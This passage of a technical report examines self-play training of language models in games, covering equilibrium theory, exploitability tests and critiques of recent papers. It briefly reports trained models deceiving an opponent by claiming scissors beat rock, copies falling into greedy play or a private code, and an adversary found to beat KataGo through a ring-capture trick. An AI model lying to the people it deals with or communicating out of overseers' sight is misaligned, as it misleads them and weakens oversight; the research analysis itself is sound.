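The cooperative model does very well with a copy of itself and badly with a greedy stranger, so its self-play score is weak evidence of how it would do with other partners. A model trained with Advantage Alignment gives up some of the joint gain but loses much less to the greedy model. The method isn't reliable yet, since two of eight training runs still ended in greedy play and all three runs on another model, Olmo3 7B, broke down. Without the term that Advantage Alignment adds, training against older versions of the model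 didn't prevent greedy play.

Piche and colleagues also trained a model against a frozen GPT-OSS-120B at low reasoning effort. The trained model learned to exploit its opponent, sometimes by claiming that scissors beat rock. A model trained in the same way against a frozen Advantage Alignment player learned to cooperate.

### Better prices and lost deals

Several recent projects train only one side of a negotiation, against a fixed opponent. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model as a buyer. The seller was the same model without the training, and the software stopped it from selling below cost. A deal earned the buyer

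R = (B − P) / |B − C|

where B is the buyer's budget, P the price and C the seller's cost. Failed talks earned zero, and offering more than the budget earned −1.

The buyer first learned to open with very low offers. After about 12 training steps, the seller began refusing so often that the deal rate dropped to its lowest point. The buyer then raised its opening offers a little, and deals recovered. Later it lowered them again without losing deals. By the end, its average reward had risen from 0.01 to 0.77 and its deal rate from 73% to 92%. In one negotiation it had a budget of $56, opened at $10 and said it could go no higher than $30, which the seller accepted.

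Some of this skill carried over to an unfamiliar seller, GPT-5.4. The trained buyer earned 0.41 and closed 75% of its deals, while the Qwen3 buyer without training had earned −0.27 and closed 60.5%. GPT-5.4 as the buyer earned less than the trained buyer, 0.18, but closed 91% of its deals. Against a seller instructed to refuse almost everything, the trained buyer earned only 0.12.

Other results show a similar tradeoff between price and agreement. In *Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?*, a 2.3-billion-parameter seller's earnings per deal rose from 0.469 to 0.496 after training, but its deal rate fell from 93.9% to 90.9% and its overall score barely changed. Additional training didn't help at that size, but it helped larger models, with the largest gain at 31 billion parameters.

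Bergemann and colleagues found that the trade-off depended on the kind of training. Fine-tuning 8- and 14-billion-parameter models on self-play transcripts roughly doubled their share of the available gain but lowered their deal rate. Reinforcement learning against a fixed frontier model then restored the deal rate but lost some of the gain. The researchers attribute this to the reward, which didn't distinguish sensibly refusing a deal from accepting a bad one. In their tournament of 15,000 negotiations between frontier models, the strongest model had both the largest share of the gain and the highest deal rate. It opened with extreme offers, then conceded enough to reach a deal.

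## What does game theory promise about self-play?

When copies of a model negotiate with each other, they can end up behaving greedily or using a private code. Game theory offers firmer guarantees for strictly zero-sum games. Mathematicians have proved that these games have a solution and that certain methods of learning from repeated play approach it. Language-model training differs from these methods in several ways, some of which matter much more than others.

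### Every finite zero-sum game has a value

Suppose one player in rock-paper-scissors has to announce a strategy before the other chooses. Announcing a single move means a certain loss. Announcing "each move one time in three" costs nothing, because every reply then wins, loses and ties equally often. In 1928 John von Neumann proved that the same is true of every two-player zero-sum game with finitely many moves: a player who may randomize loses nothing by announcing first. In symbols,

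max_x min_y xᵀAy = min_y max_x xᵀAy

where A is the table of payoffs to the first player, and x and y are the probabilities with which the two players choose their moves. The number on both sides is the game's *value*. It is 0 for rock-paper-scissors and −1/18 of a chip for the first player in Kuhn poker. A player with an equilibrium strategy averages at least the value against any opponent.

Roughgarden (2018), in *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics*, also concludes that each player's average payoff is the same in every equilibrium of a zero-sum game, and that a computer can find an equilibrium in time that grows polynomially with the size of the payoff table.

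Adversarial Taboo has a value too, and therefore an unexploitable way to play, provided the rules limit the number of turns and the length of each line. Without such limits the theorem may fail, since some zero-sum games with infinitely many moves have no value. But nobody can compute this way of playing from the table, because the table is far too large to write down. LLaMA-2 builds text from a vocabulary of 32,000 pieces, so there are about 10^90 possible lines of 20 pieces.

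### Learning the solution by playing

George Brown proposed a simpler approach, *fictitious play*, around 1950. In every round, each player counts how often the opponent has made each move so far, then chooses the move that would earn the most against those frequencies.

In fictitious play, each player chooses the best reply to the frequencies of the opponent's past moves. If both players start with rock in rock-paper-scissors and repeat their last move whenever two moves are tied for best, they then play paper three times, scissors six times, rock nine times and paper twelve times. The runs keep getting longer, but the total number of rounds grows faster, so the overall frequency of each move approaches one-third. Julia Robinson proved in 1951 that the overall frequencies in fictitious play approach equilibrium in every finite two-player zero-sum game.

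Fictitious play can converge extremely slowly. In 1959 Samuel Karlin conjectured that the *gap*, the total amount the two players could gain by switching to best responses, shrinks at least as fast as 1/√t after t rounds. At that rate, shrinking the gap to a tenth of its size takes 100 times as many rounds. *Tie-breaking Agnostic Lower Bound for Fictitious Play* (Wang, 2025) disproved the conjecture with a game of ten moves per player, in which the same reduction takes about 1,000 times as many rounds. *Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play* (Abernethy, Lazarsfeld and Wibisono, 2026) constructed a family of even slower games. One with 20 moves per player needs about 10,000 times as many rounds, and convergence can be arbitrarily slow in larger games in the family.

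Faster methods rely on *regret*, which is how much more per round a player would have earned by making the best single move every time. If both players' regret is small, their average strategies are close to equilibrium. The proof is short. Let v be the first player's average payoff, let x̂ and ŷ be the two average strategies, and suppose that neither player's regret exceeds ε/2. Then no single move would have earned the first player more than v + ε/2 against ŷ. Likewise, no single move by the second player would have held the first below v − ε/2 against x̂. Subtracting gives

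max_x xᵀAŷ − min_y x̂ᵀAy ≤ ε

so the gap is at most ε. The argument works because one number, v, describes both players' results, which is true only when their payoffs cancel.

Roughgarden describes a smoothed version of fictitious play that keeps regret small by choosing better moves more often instead of always choosing the best one. The number of rounds it needs to bring average regret down to ε grows with log(n)/ε², where n is the number of moves. Even with 10^90 moves, log(n) is only about 207. But after every round, the player must know what each of the n moves would have earned.

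For games with hidden information, such as poker, researchers use *counterfactual regret minimization* (CFR), introduced in 2007. *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* (Rudolph, Lichtlé et al., 2025) describes it as the gold standard when a computer can list every situation in the game. CFR keeps a running total of regret for each move in each situation. Each round, it calculates how much better or worse each move would have done than the player's current mix of moves, and adds the result to that move's total. Results count more in situations that the deal and the opponent's play often lead to. The player then usually chooses among the moves with positive totals, in proportion to those totals. If a player holding the queen and facing a bet has a total of 6 for folding and 2 for calling, it folds 75% of the time in the next round. Keeping regret low in every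 situation keeps it low in the whole game, so the average strategy approaches equilibrium.

### The latest policy can go round in circles

All of these results are about averages, but plain self-play keeps only the latest policy. In rock-paper-scissors, the best response to rock is paper, to paper is scissors, and to scissors is rock again. Each new policy beats the previous one 100% of the time, but the policies keep cycling without getting stronger overall.

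Taking small steps instead of jumping to the best response doesn't solve the problem. Gidel, Berard and colleagues (2018), in *A Variational Inequality Perspective on Generative Adversarial Networks*, use a very simple game to explain why training is unstable when one network produces images and another tries to tell them from real ones. One player picks a number x and wants the product xy to be large. The other picks y and wants it to be small. The equilibrium is x = y = 0. Suppose that at each step both players move a little in the direction that helps them:

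x ← x + 0.1 · y

y ← y − 0.1 · x

The squares of the new values add up to 1.01 · (x² + y²), so the squared distance from equilibrium grows by 1% at every step. After 100 steps, the squared distance has grown by a factor of 1.01^100, or about 2.70, and the distance by a factor of about 1.64. The players circle the equilibrium and drift slowly outward. The table shows what happens if they start at a distance of 1.

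| Steps | Distance of the latest point | Distance of the average of all points |
|---|---|---|
| 63 (one full circle) | 1.37 | 0.06 |
| 100 | 1.64 | 0.26 |
| 1,000 | 145 | 1.4 |

For the first few circles, points on opposite sides nearly cancel, so the average stays much closer to equilibrium than the latest point does. In the long run, the drift moves the average away from equilibrium too. If the players update in turn instead of at the same time, the latest point stays within bounds but never converges, while the average converges to zero.

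Probabilities can't grow without limit as x and y do here, and smaller steps weaken the drift, but the circling remains. *Cycles in adversarial regularized learning* (2017) proves that, in the limit of very small steps, a broad family of learning rules keeps returning close to its starting point in any zero-sum game with an equilibrium that uses every move. *From Poincaré Recurrence to Convergence in Imperfect Information Games* (2020) extends the result to games with hidden information. For essentially the same family of rules, *Learning in games via reinforcement and regularization* (2014) proves that the average strategy over time still converges. However, *Online Learning in Periodic Zero-Sum Games* (Fiez and Sim, 2021) shows that this average can miss the equilibrium when the payoffs vary periodically, even though the equilibrium stays the same.

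In Kuhn poker, the average of a player's past policies can be much better than any one of them. Suppose the second player never bluffs with the jack during two-thirds of training and always bluffs with it during the other third. These policies have exploitabilities of 1/9 and 2/9 of a chip, respectively. A player that picks one of its past policies at random before each hand bluffs with the jack one-third of the time, which is the equilibrium frequency, so its exploitability is zero. Keeping only the latest policy would leave the player with an exploitability of at least 1/9 of a chip, whenever training stopped.

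Playing the average policy therefore means either storing old policies and picking one at random at the start of each game, or training another model to imitate them all. Averaging the networks' weights is easier, but it generally doesn't produce the same policy.

### Keeping past opponents

Some methods fix the cycling by training the learner against its past opponents as well as the latest one. The *double oracle* algorithm starts with a small set of policies and plays them all against one another. It finds the equilibrium of the smaller game in which each player just chooses a policy from this set, then adds a best response to that equilibrium mixture. It repeats this until no new policy can beat the mixture.

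In rock-paper-scissors, if the set contains only rock, the algorithm adds paper. The equilibrium for rock and paper is to always play paper, so the algorithm adds scissors next. The equilibrium for all three is to play each one-third of the time, and the algorithm stops. Plain self-play finds the same moves in the same order but keeps only the latest one.

PSRO (policy-space response oracles, 2017), the deep-learning version, uses reinforcement learning to train an approximate best response. Neural fictitious self-play (2016) adapts fictitious play in a similar way. One network learns a best response, and a second learns to imitate all the moves the first has made during training, and so approximates the average policy.

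The main drawback is the amount of computation needed. In PSRO, every new member of the set requires a full run of reinforcement learning, and the set can need many members.

### Pulling toward a reference policy

Regularization is meant to make the latest policy itself converge. In the game with payoff xy, suppose we add a weak pull toward zero, so that x changes by 0.1 · (y − 0.1x) and y by 0.1 · (−x − 0.1y). The squared distance then shrinks by about 1% per step. After 100 steps the distance is 0.61, compared with 1.64 without the pull.

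That pull was toward the equilibrium, which nobody knows in advance in a real game. If the pull is toward x = 1, y = 0 instead, play settles about 0.1 away from equilibrium. If the players then use the point where play settled as the new reference point for the pull, play settles about 0.01 away, and each repetition brings it about ten times closer.

*Magnetic mirror descent* applies the same idea to policies. Rudolph and colleagues write its update as

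π_(t+1) = argmax_π E[q(a)] − α · KL(π ‖ ρ) − (1/η) · KL(π ‖ π_t)

where q(a) is the expected payoff of move a and ρ is the reference policy, or "magnet". The first term favors moves that pay well. The second pulls the policy toward the reference, with strength α. The third limits how far the policy can move in one update.

*Abstracting Imperfect Information Away from Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (2023) shows that when ρ is uniform, the policy converges to one in which each move's probability is proportional to e^(q/α). With α = 0.1, a move worth 0.2 less than the only alternative still gets a probability of about 12%. *NashDreamer* (2026) notes that a fixed magnet therefore leads to a "quantal response equilibrium", in which players make worse moves less often but never stop making them, and some exploitability always remains.

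DeepNash, DeepMind's program for the hidden-information board game Stratego, gets around this by changing its reference from time to time. Its method, Regularized Nash Dynamics, penalizes a player for straying from the reference and adds the same amount to the opponent's reward, so the game stays zero-sum. According to *Test-time Reinforcement Learning in Imperfect Information Games* (2026), researchers have proved that play eventually converges if the reference slowly follows the policy or the pull toward the reference gradually fades. The proofs apply to strategies that assign probabilities to whole plans or sequences of moves. They don't cover DeepNash's move-by-move choices, but DeepNash still plays Stratego very well.

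### Ordinary policy gradients do well in these games

PPO is a standard policy-gradient method with much the same components. It favors moves that earn high rewards, limits the size of each update and usually includes an entropy bonus, which pushes play toward uniform. Rudolph and colleagues suspected that PPO had a bad reputation in hidden-information games mainly because earlier researchers hadn't tuned it properly.

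They tested this with 7,000 training runs on five games, including a form of Liar's Dice and versions of tic-tac-toe in which players can't see each other's moves. Each game has millions of distinct situations but is small enough for a computer to calculate exploitability exactly. PPO, magnetic mirror descent and PPG, a method related to PPO, did best overall. Neural fictitious self-play and Regularized Nash Dynamics matched them in a few cases, while PSRO and a method based on CFR were mostly far behind.

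The researchers who tuned the methods had also predicted this result, though they gave every method the same number of settings to try. Four of the five games are similar, and the runs stopped at 10 million steps, when the other methods may still have been improving. The experiment shows that self-play with a well-tuned policy gradient can reach low exploitability without a population of opponents. The successful settings used more regularization than is usual outside games, so the experiment doesn't show that self-play works without it.

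The choice of reference matters most when most moves are bad. *EMAgnet* (Maidment, Lanier and colleagues, 2026) replaces the uniform reference with a moving average of the network's own recent weights. In ordinary biased rock-paper-scissors, this did about as well as the uniform reference. In a second version, players had to walk across a grid to select each move, and most paths ended in a forfeit. There, the moving reference converged within 2 million steps, while one uniform version learned nothing for about 7 million and another stayed highly exploitable throughout. A uniform reference keeps pulling the player toward forfeiting, and by the time the pull has faded enough to be harmless, it is too weak to keep the player mixing its moves.

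The choice of reference matters for language models because almost every random string of text is a bad move. A uniform reference would pull the model toward gibberish, so the natural choice is the pretrained model or a recent average of the model in training.

### Where language-model training departs from the theory

Hao and colleagues write that self-play lets language models "converge toward optimal strategies", but they don't prove it. The convergence theorems mostly concern players that store separate probabilities for every situation. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) notes that reinforcement learning has no global convergence guarantees outside this "tabular" setting. *GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites a proof that regularized policy gradients approach equilibrium in time polynomial in the number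 of states, but a conversation has an astronomical number of possible states. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) proves a safety guarantee that holds only if play reaches equilibrium.

For a game like Taboo, the most serious departure from the theory is probably that the model tries so few of its possible moves. CFR considers every move in every situation, while a policy gradient learns only from replies the model happens to produce. If the pretrained model would use a certain winning trick once in a million turns, the trick would have about a 5% chance of appearing in a full SPIRAL run of 51,200 turns, so training would most likely never reward it. Self-play could then settle on an equilibrium of a smaller game, limited to what the model already tends to write, and a person who talks differently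 could still beat the model.

A pull toward the pretrained model makes this worse. With a reference ρ, magnetic mirror descent converges to probabilities proportional to ρ · e^(q/α). If q is 1 higher for the trick than for everything else and α is 0.2, the trick's odds rise by a factor of e^5, or about 148. The model would still use it only about once in 6,700 turns.

Starting some games from positions in recorded play can help with exploration, but *Data-Augmented Game Starts for Accelerating Self-Play Exploration in Imperfect Information Games* (2026) found that this can bias the equilibrium the players learn. In poker, for example, what a bet reveals about a player's card depends on how often players bet with each card, and choosing the starting positions by hand can change those frequencies.

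Payoffs that aren't zero-sum can remove the guarantee. Lloyd Shapley showed in 1964 that fictitious play never converges in a variation of rock-paper-scissors in which the payoffs don't cancel. For the same reason, the theorems don't rule out greedy play in Trust-and-Split, where the greedy outcome may itself be stable. Small bonuses only weaken the guarantee. If each player can collect between 0 and δ per game on top of a zero-sum result, the regret argument above still works, but the gap can be as large as ε + 2δ. A bonus of 0.05 adds at most 0.1 to the gap. MARSHAL's bonus for short replies goes up to 0.5, which adds 1 or more to the bound, too much for it to be useful if a win is worth 1. SPIRAL avoids this problem because its rewards are strictly zero-sum.

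SPIRAL, however, always plays against its latest copy and keeps its latest weights, with no KL penalty. It uses neither averaging nor regularization, so the theory doesn't rule out cycling over its 400 updates. Cycling is a greater danger in Kuhn poker than in tic-tac-toe, where both players see everything and a player can be unexploitable without randomizing. This gap may be serious, but closing it would take fairly little storage. A moving reference needs only one extra copy of the weights. Storing all 400 versions of a 4-billion-parameter model, at about 8 gigabytes each, would take 3.2 terabytes.

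SPAG's KL penalty keeps the model close to the copy that played the latest batch, so it corresponds to the third term in the formula for magnetic mirror descent, not to the pull toward ρ. The instruction data in SPAG's loss does pull the model back toward ordinary behavior, but on different prompts from the ones it sees in the game. SPAG runs only three rounds of self-play, which leaves little time either to cycle through strategies or to approach an equilibrium.

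Learning only from wins, as SPAG does, matters less unless the game has many ties. Suppose a defender on its last turn can either ask for another hint and tie, or make a guess with a 10% chance of being right. In the zero-sum game, the guess is worth 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8 and the tie is worth 0, so the defender should take the tie. If only wins count, the guess is worth 0.1 and the tie is still worth 0, so training favors the guess. A defender trained this way could be quite exploitable under the zero-sum rules even if its training converged perfectly.

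Using one network for both roles seems to matter least. Maidment and colleagues did this in all their experiments, telling the network which player it was, and still reached low exploitability in Kuhn poker and a small bidding game. The roles can interfere with each other during training, which is one reason SPIRAL uses a separate baseline for each. Two copies can also share a blind spot, as when Liao and colleagues' negotiators both submitted the wrong player's share. But two networks trained separately from the same pretrained model would probably share many of those blind spots too.

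## Has any of this training been shown to approach equilibrium?

A limited search found no published measurement of the exact exploitability of a language model trained by self-play. The convergence theorems don't cover these systems as researchers train them in practice, so showing that training approaches equilibrium would require a measurement. Researchers mostly report win rates instead, but a win rate can rise while the policy remains easy to exploit.

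### What different tests can show

In a symmetric zero-sum game, every policy, however bad, averages zero against a copy of itself, so an even score in self-play is not evidence that a policy is near equilibrium. Let v(σ, σ) be the average score of a policy σ against itself. Swapping the players reverses the sign of the score but leaves the game unchanged, so v(σ, σ) = −v(σ, σ) = 0. If the two seats differ, as in Kuhn poker, the scores still cancel when each copy plays both seats equally often.

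Two copies that always play rock tie every game, but both would lose every game to a player who chose paper. *GARIP* (2026) reports that after plain self-play by gradient ascent on rock-paper-scissors, the two players' combined exploitability was 1.999 out of a possible 2. SPIRAL's scores of 51% to 52% also come from a model playing a near-copy of itself, the version from 16 steps earlier.

Wins over a fixed opponent are more informative, but only about that opponent, even if it plays an equilibrium strategy. Caen and colleagues built flawed players for Leduc Hold'em by distorting an equilibrium strategy in situations where it chooses randomly among moves. Exploitability was 1.26 big blinds (the basic betting unit) per hand for their over-aggressive "maniac" and 0.15 for a slightly passive player. Yet the equilibrium strategy won only 0.018 big blinds per hand from the maniac and 0.041 from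 the passive player. As in Kuhn poker, an equilibrium opponent doesn't punish a player for choosing among those moves with the wrong probabilities.

Measuring exploitability requires finding an opponent's best response to the trained policy. For *NashDreamer*, software computes this exactly by reading the trained policy's move probabilities in every situation that can arise, then searching the whole game tree for the opponent's best reply. Rawat counts 12 such situations in Kuhn poker, six for each player. Each situation allows two moves, so a player has 2⁶ = 64 complete plans, and a computer can try them all.

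These measurements are useful even when a theorem seems to guarantee convergence. In Rawat's Kuhn poker experiment, CFR brought the two players' combined exploitability below 0.01 within 930 iterations, but fictitious play was still at 0.33 after 2,000. The classical theorem about fictitious play assumes that each player chooses a complete plan in advance. *GARIP* also tested two regularized methods on Kuhn poker at their default settings. Regularized Nash Dynamics finished at 0.30 and magnetic mirror descent at 0.54, although better tuning would probably have helped.

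In larger games, researchers have to train the opponent instead. *NashPG* (2025) trains it for 10,000 updates. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) applies the test to Solly, an agent that learned the bluffing game Liar's Poker through self-play, and trains a separate opponent, or exploiter, for each position at the table. The exploiters earned about 1.0 per round against a version of Solly trained for 10,000 steps, and less against later versions.

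That is good evidence of improvement, although a better exploiter might have found more weaknesses. The results can also be very noisy. In the Coin Game, *GARIP*'s exploiters earned −1.72 on average against plain self-play and −0.04 against fictitious self-play, with spreads of more than 2 points across ten runs.

### What happened in Go

In 2022 Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained an adversary against a frozen copy of KataGo, an open Go program that had played millions of games against itself and could beat any human professional. The adversary exposed a serious weakness, winning more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings.

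Amateurs could beat the adversary, but it beat KataGo by getting it to form a large ring of stones, then surrounding and capturing the ring. KataGo didn't detect the danger until it was too late. One of the researchers, a strong amateur player, learned to win the same way without a computer's help. KataGo's developers added positions of this kind to its training, but new adversaries could still beat the updated program.

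Self-play had better conditions in Go than it has with language models. Go has a fixed list of legal moves, both players see the whole board, and the reward is strictly zero-sum. KataGo still had a weakness that its own copies almost never exploited. A SPIRAL model that has played fewer than 10,000 games against itself could easily have one too.

### When every game ends the same way

In conversational games, self-play can also stop producing anything to learn from. *Breaking the Impasse* (May 2026) describes this failure and proposes a remedy, Dual-scale Evolutionary Policy Training (DEPT). The researchers used three games. In Don't Say It, each player has a secret word and wins if the opponent says it. In Negotiation, players with private valuations trade five kinds of resources, and the one who ends up better off wins. In Two Dollar, players divide $2 while following secret instructions,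 such as a minimum share to accept.

When the researchers trained Qwen3-4B-Base on Negotiation by ordinary self-play, its games grew longer and its average reward rose, but its win rate against a fixed Gemini-2.0 model declined. The reward probably rose because the model made fewer formatting errors, each of which carried a 1.5-point penalty. The increase isn't evidence of better bargaining, because wins and losses between two copies of the same model always cancel.

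Meanwhile, almost all the self-play games had begun to end the same way. The researchers track this with *match entropy*,

H = −(1 / log 3) · Σ p · log p

where the sum runs over the probabilities of a win, a draw and a loss for one of the players. H is 1 if the three results are equally common and 0 if only one ever occurs. With probabilities of 60%, 20% and 20%, it is 0.87. With 98%, 1% and 1%, it is 0.10.

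As H approaches zero, so does the usual advantage. A player who wins 98% of games, draws 1% and loses 1% has an average reward of 0.97, so another win has an advantage of only 0.03. The rare draws and losses still have large advantages, but each update uses only 128 turns, or about 13 games if each lasts the full ten turns. At these rates, roughly three batches in four would contain only wins for that player.

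A policy can stop changing without being at equilibrium. Learning stops when the model's current replies all lead to the same result, whereas equilibrium requires that no possible reply would lead to a better one. For example, a player might always accept bad trades and therefore always lose. It could do better by refusing, but if it never refuses, training has no better result to reinforce.

A model can also play an equilibrium strategy and still rarely win. In Negotiation, a player who rejects every trade gets a draw when the turns run out. Either player can guarantee a draw this way, so the value of the game is zero and refusing every trade is an equilibrium strategy. Two copies that had learned to refuse would stop improving, play long games and rarely beat Gemini, yet no opponent could exploit them. *Breaking the Impasse* doesn't report which result became most common, so the falling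 win rate alone doesn't show whether the model had become easier to exploit.

### Forcing the results to vary

DEPT tries to detect a stall and then change the advantages so that learning resumes. It keeps two running averages of each player's reward. After every game, the fast baseline moves halfway toward the new result, while the slow one moves only 5% of the way. A large difference between them suggests that performance is changing, so the method calculates a stagnation score,

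s = 1 − tanh(|b_fast − b_slow|)

which is close to 1 when the two baselines agree. It combines this score with match entropy to set the strength of the intervention:

λ = s · √(1 − H)

When results vary, H is high and λ stays small. If nearly every game ends the same way and the two baselines agree, λ approaches 1.

The method also records the highest and lowest values that the fast baseline has ever reached, V_max and V_min. It uses V_max as the reference for the most common result and V_min for any other. The baseline for a game is then

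b = (1 − λ) · b_slow + λ · V

where V is V_max or V_min, depending on how that game ended. The advantage is the reward minus b, as usual.

Suppose that V_max is 1 and V_min is −1 for the player who wins 98% of games. Values this extreme are easy to reach, because five wins in a row take the fast baseline from 0 to 0.97. With H = 0.10 and s close to 1, λ is about 0.95, and the advantages are as follows.

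| Player's result | Usual winner, ordinary baseline | Usual winner, DEPT | Usual loser, ordinary baseline | Usual loser, DEPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win | +0.03 | 0.00 | +1.97 | +2.00 |
| Draw | −0.97 | +0.90 | +0.97 | +1.00 |
| Loss | −1.97 | −0.10 | −0.03 | −1.90 |

DEPT mainly affects the player that usually loses. Under ordinary training, another loss barely changes that player's behavior, but DEPT makes every reply the player gave in that game much less likely, which pushes it to try something else. That could help a negotiator that never tries refusing a trade.

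DEPT also gives the usual winner zero advantage for a win and its largest advantage for a draw. Subtracting an ordinary baseline leaves the average direction of the update unchanged because the baseline doesn't depend on how the current game ends. DEPT's baseline depends on the result, so it effectively gives the players a different game that isn't zero-sum.

This could go wrong in tic-tac-toe, where perfect players always draw. Their match entropy is zero, their two baselines agree and λ is 1. If the fast baseline was ever positive, DEPT would give every draw a negative advantage and push both players away from perfect play. The researchers use match entropy to tell whether steady results mean success or failure, but this works only in games where good play leads to varied results.

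A model can get varied results against a copy of itself and still play badly. Suppose two copies play rock-paper-scissors, and both choose rock 50% of the time, paper 25% and scissors 25%. They tie 37.5% of their games and split the rest evenly, so match entropy is above 0.99. But an opponent who always plays paper wins half its games against either copy and loses a quarter. *Breaking the Impasse* argues in its mathematical appendix that DEPT keeps the updates from vanishing, but it doesn't show that they lead to equilibrium.

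### Better win rates, but against whom?

The researchers tested every method against three fixed opponents: GPT-5.1, Gemini-2.5-flash-lite and Gemini-2.0-flash-lite. The table shows average win rates for Qwen3-4B-Base, in percent.

| Training | Don't Say It | Negotiation | Two Dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.4 | 1.0 | 1.6 |
| SPAG | 26.2 | 16.8 | 25.5 |
| GRPO | 42.0 | 19.2 | 27.9 |
| MARSHAL's method | 40.9 | 20.7 | 27.7 |
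| SPIRAL | 45.9 | 16.8 | 27.7 |
| DEPT | 56.7 | 32.4 | 34.1 |

With the 8-billion-parameter model, DEPT won 54.6% of its games at Don't Say It and 31.9% at Negotiation, compared with 37.9% and 17.3% for SPIRAL. The researchers used the last checkpoint for DEPT but the best checkpoint for each of the others, because the other methods got so much worse during training. DEPT's lead in Negotiation would be larger if they had used the last checkpoint for every method.

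DEPT's lead over SPIRAL depends heavily on the opponent. In Negotiation, the smaller DEPT model won 43.7% of its games against Gemini-2.0, and SPIRAL won 14.8%. Against GPT-5.1, the figures were 17.8% and 15.1%, so the lead fell from 28.9 points to 2.7. Unlike average scores, these win rates count a draw the same as a loss, so a player who refuses every trade would win 0% of its games even though no opponent could exploit it.

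The lead also shrank in a harder version of Negotiation. In the standard game, the resources keep the same order of value; ore, for example, is always worth more than wheat. When the researchers randomized the values and cut the game to six turns, DEPT won 15.4% and SPIRAL 12.6%. Some of the original lead may therefore have come from learning which resources are usually valuable.

In one of the researchers' examples, a model trained with DEPT still makes an easily exploited mistake. Its opponent offers three units of wood for two of ore. The model correctly calculates that it would receive goods worth 36 and give up goods worth 80, but then reasons that accepting will increase the value of its resources, and accepts. The researchers present this as an example of effective reasoning. One bad trade doesn't show how often the model makes such mistakes, but an opponent trained against it would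 be rewarded for exploiting them.

DEPT did improve scores outside the games, but a model could improve at these tests without getting closer to equilibrium. Across the eight reasoning benchmarks that Liu and colleagues used for SPIRAL, the smaller model averaged 31.1 before training, 34.7 after SPIRAL and 38.7 after DEPT. The larger model averaged 41.2 after DEPT, only 0.7 points more than after GRPO.

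### Zero exploitation by two scripted players

The published result that comes closest to a claim of equilibrium doesn't involve self-play. Arumugam, Manku and Dhanda (2026), in *Safe Equilibrium Policy Optimization for Strategic Agent Policies*, report zero exploitation in Kuhn poker for two language models, Gemma 4 E4B and Qwen 3.5-4B. Their method, SEPO, first trains a model to imitate scripted strategies and then uses reinforcement learning against scripted opponents. Its objective is

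J = u − λ_e · e − λ_c · c − λ_x · x

where u is the model's average payoff, e is how much hostile opponents gain from it, c is how often it colludes with a partner and x is the harm to others outside the game. The λ terms set the weight of each penalty. The researchers also tried the method on the prisoner's dilemma, auctions and two negotiation games. In Kuhn poker they used only the first penalty, with a weight of 1.5.

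To estimate e, the software has the model play a pool of adversarial scripts and averages what each script earns above a fair payoff. For Kuhn poker, the pool contains only two scripts, one that approximates the equilibrium strategy and one that always bets. Arumugam and colleagues say this measures the pool's advantage, not the worst case.

A player can have a clear weakness and still do well against both scripted opponents. Suppose the second player follows the equilibrium strategy but always calls a bet with the queen, instead of one time in three. The equilibrium opponent gains nothing, because calling and folding with the queen are equally good against it. The opponent that always bets does worse than before, because it bets with every jack and the queen now always calls and wins.

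A best-responding first player would stop bluffing with the jack and always bet the king. The king then earns 2 chips against the queen and 1 against the jack, an average of 3/2. The jack still averages −1 and the queen −1/3, so the first player averages (−1 − 1/3 + 3/2) / 3 = +1/18, compared with −1/18 at equilibrium. The habit therefore loses 1/9 of a chip per hand, the same as never bluffing with the jack, and neither script would reveal it.

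The results for Kuhn poker are below. The payoffs come from a separate pool of training opponents.

| Model and stage | Payoff per hand | Hostile pool's advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma, untrained | −0.256 | 0.211 |
| Gemma, after imitation | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Gemma, end of SEPO | +0.249 | 0.000 |
| Qwen, untrained | +0.033 | 0.705 |
| Qwen, after imitation | −0.113 | 0.347 |
| Qwen, SEPO step 75 | −0.267 | 0.000 |
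| Qwen, end of SEPO | +0.031 | 0.847 |

Gemma had already reached zero exploitation before reinforcement learning began. About 45% of its examples came from the script that approximates equilibrium, so it may have copied enough of that strategy to pass. Qwen reached zero at step 75, but by then its payoff against the training opponents had fallen from +0.033 to −0.267. By the end, its payoff had recovered, but the hostile pool's advantage had risen to 0.847, higher than against the untrained model. The claim of zero exploitation for both models therefore depends on choosing the checkpoint where Qwen happened to pass.

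Gemma's final payoff of +0.249 per hand is too high to have come from equilibrium opponents. Against an equilibrium player, no one can average more than 1/18 of a chip (about 0.056) per hand in the second seat, or more than zero over both seats. SEPO rescales payoffs during training. If the reported figure is on that scale, it equals about 0.17 chips, which is still three times the second-seat limit. The training pool contains the near-equilibrium script and two weaker players, one tight and passive and the other loose and aggressive, so the profit must have come mainly from the weaker two.

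That doesn't prove Gemma had left equilibrium, because an equilibrium strategy can also win more from opponents who make outright mistakes. But large profits in Kuhn poker are a typical sign of exploiting weak players. In *AlphaExploitem*, an agent trained to exploit weak opponents earned about 0.38 big blinds per hand from a pool of flawed players, while a version trained only against past copies of itself earned about 0.03.

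It's also unclear whether SEPO's penalty had any effect. GRPO compares each game's reward with the average for its group, so a penalty P that every game in the group shares cancels out:

(u − P) − (mean(u) − P) = u − mean(u)

Arumugam and colleagues point this out and say they avoid it by estimating the exploitation penalty separately for each game. But their printed algorithm calculates one penalty before the games start and subtracts it from every reward, so the penalty still cancels when the algorithm compares rewards round by round. If the software follows the printed algorithm, reinforcement learning trained the models on payoff alone.

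The strongest result for SEPO comes from a negotiation game with private valuations. After imitation, the hostile pool's advantage over Gemma rose from 0.06 to 6.03, apparently because the model had learned to concede too much. Reinforcement learning reduced that advantage to 0.14, and Gemma's payoff reached 10.93, compared with 6.04 before any training. But the hostile pool again contained only two scripts, and both simply make large demands.

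### Adding an equilibrium solver

Some researchers compute an equilibrium for a simplified version of the conversation instead of relying on self-play to find one. Xu, Gu and colleagues (2025) did this in *Learning Strategic Language Agents in the Werewolf Game* for a seven-player game of hidden roles. Each night, two werewolves secretly choose a player to eliminate, while two of the villagers have special roles: the Seer can check a player's role, and the Doctor can protect someone. During the day, everyone discusses who the werewolves are and votes someone out.

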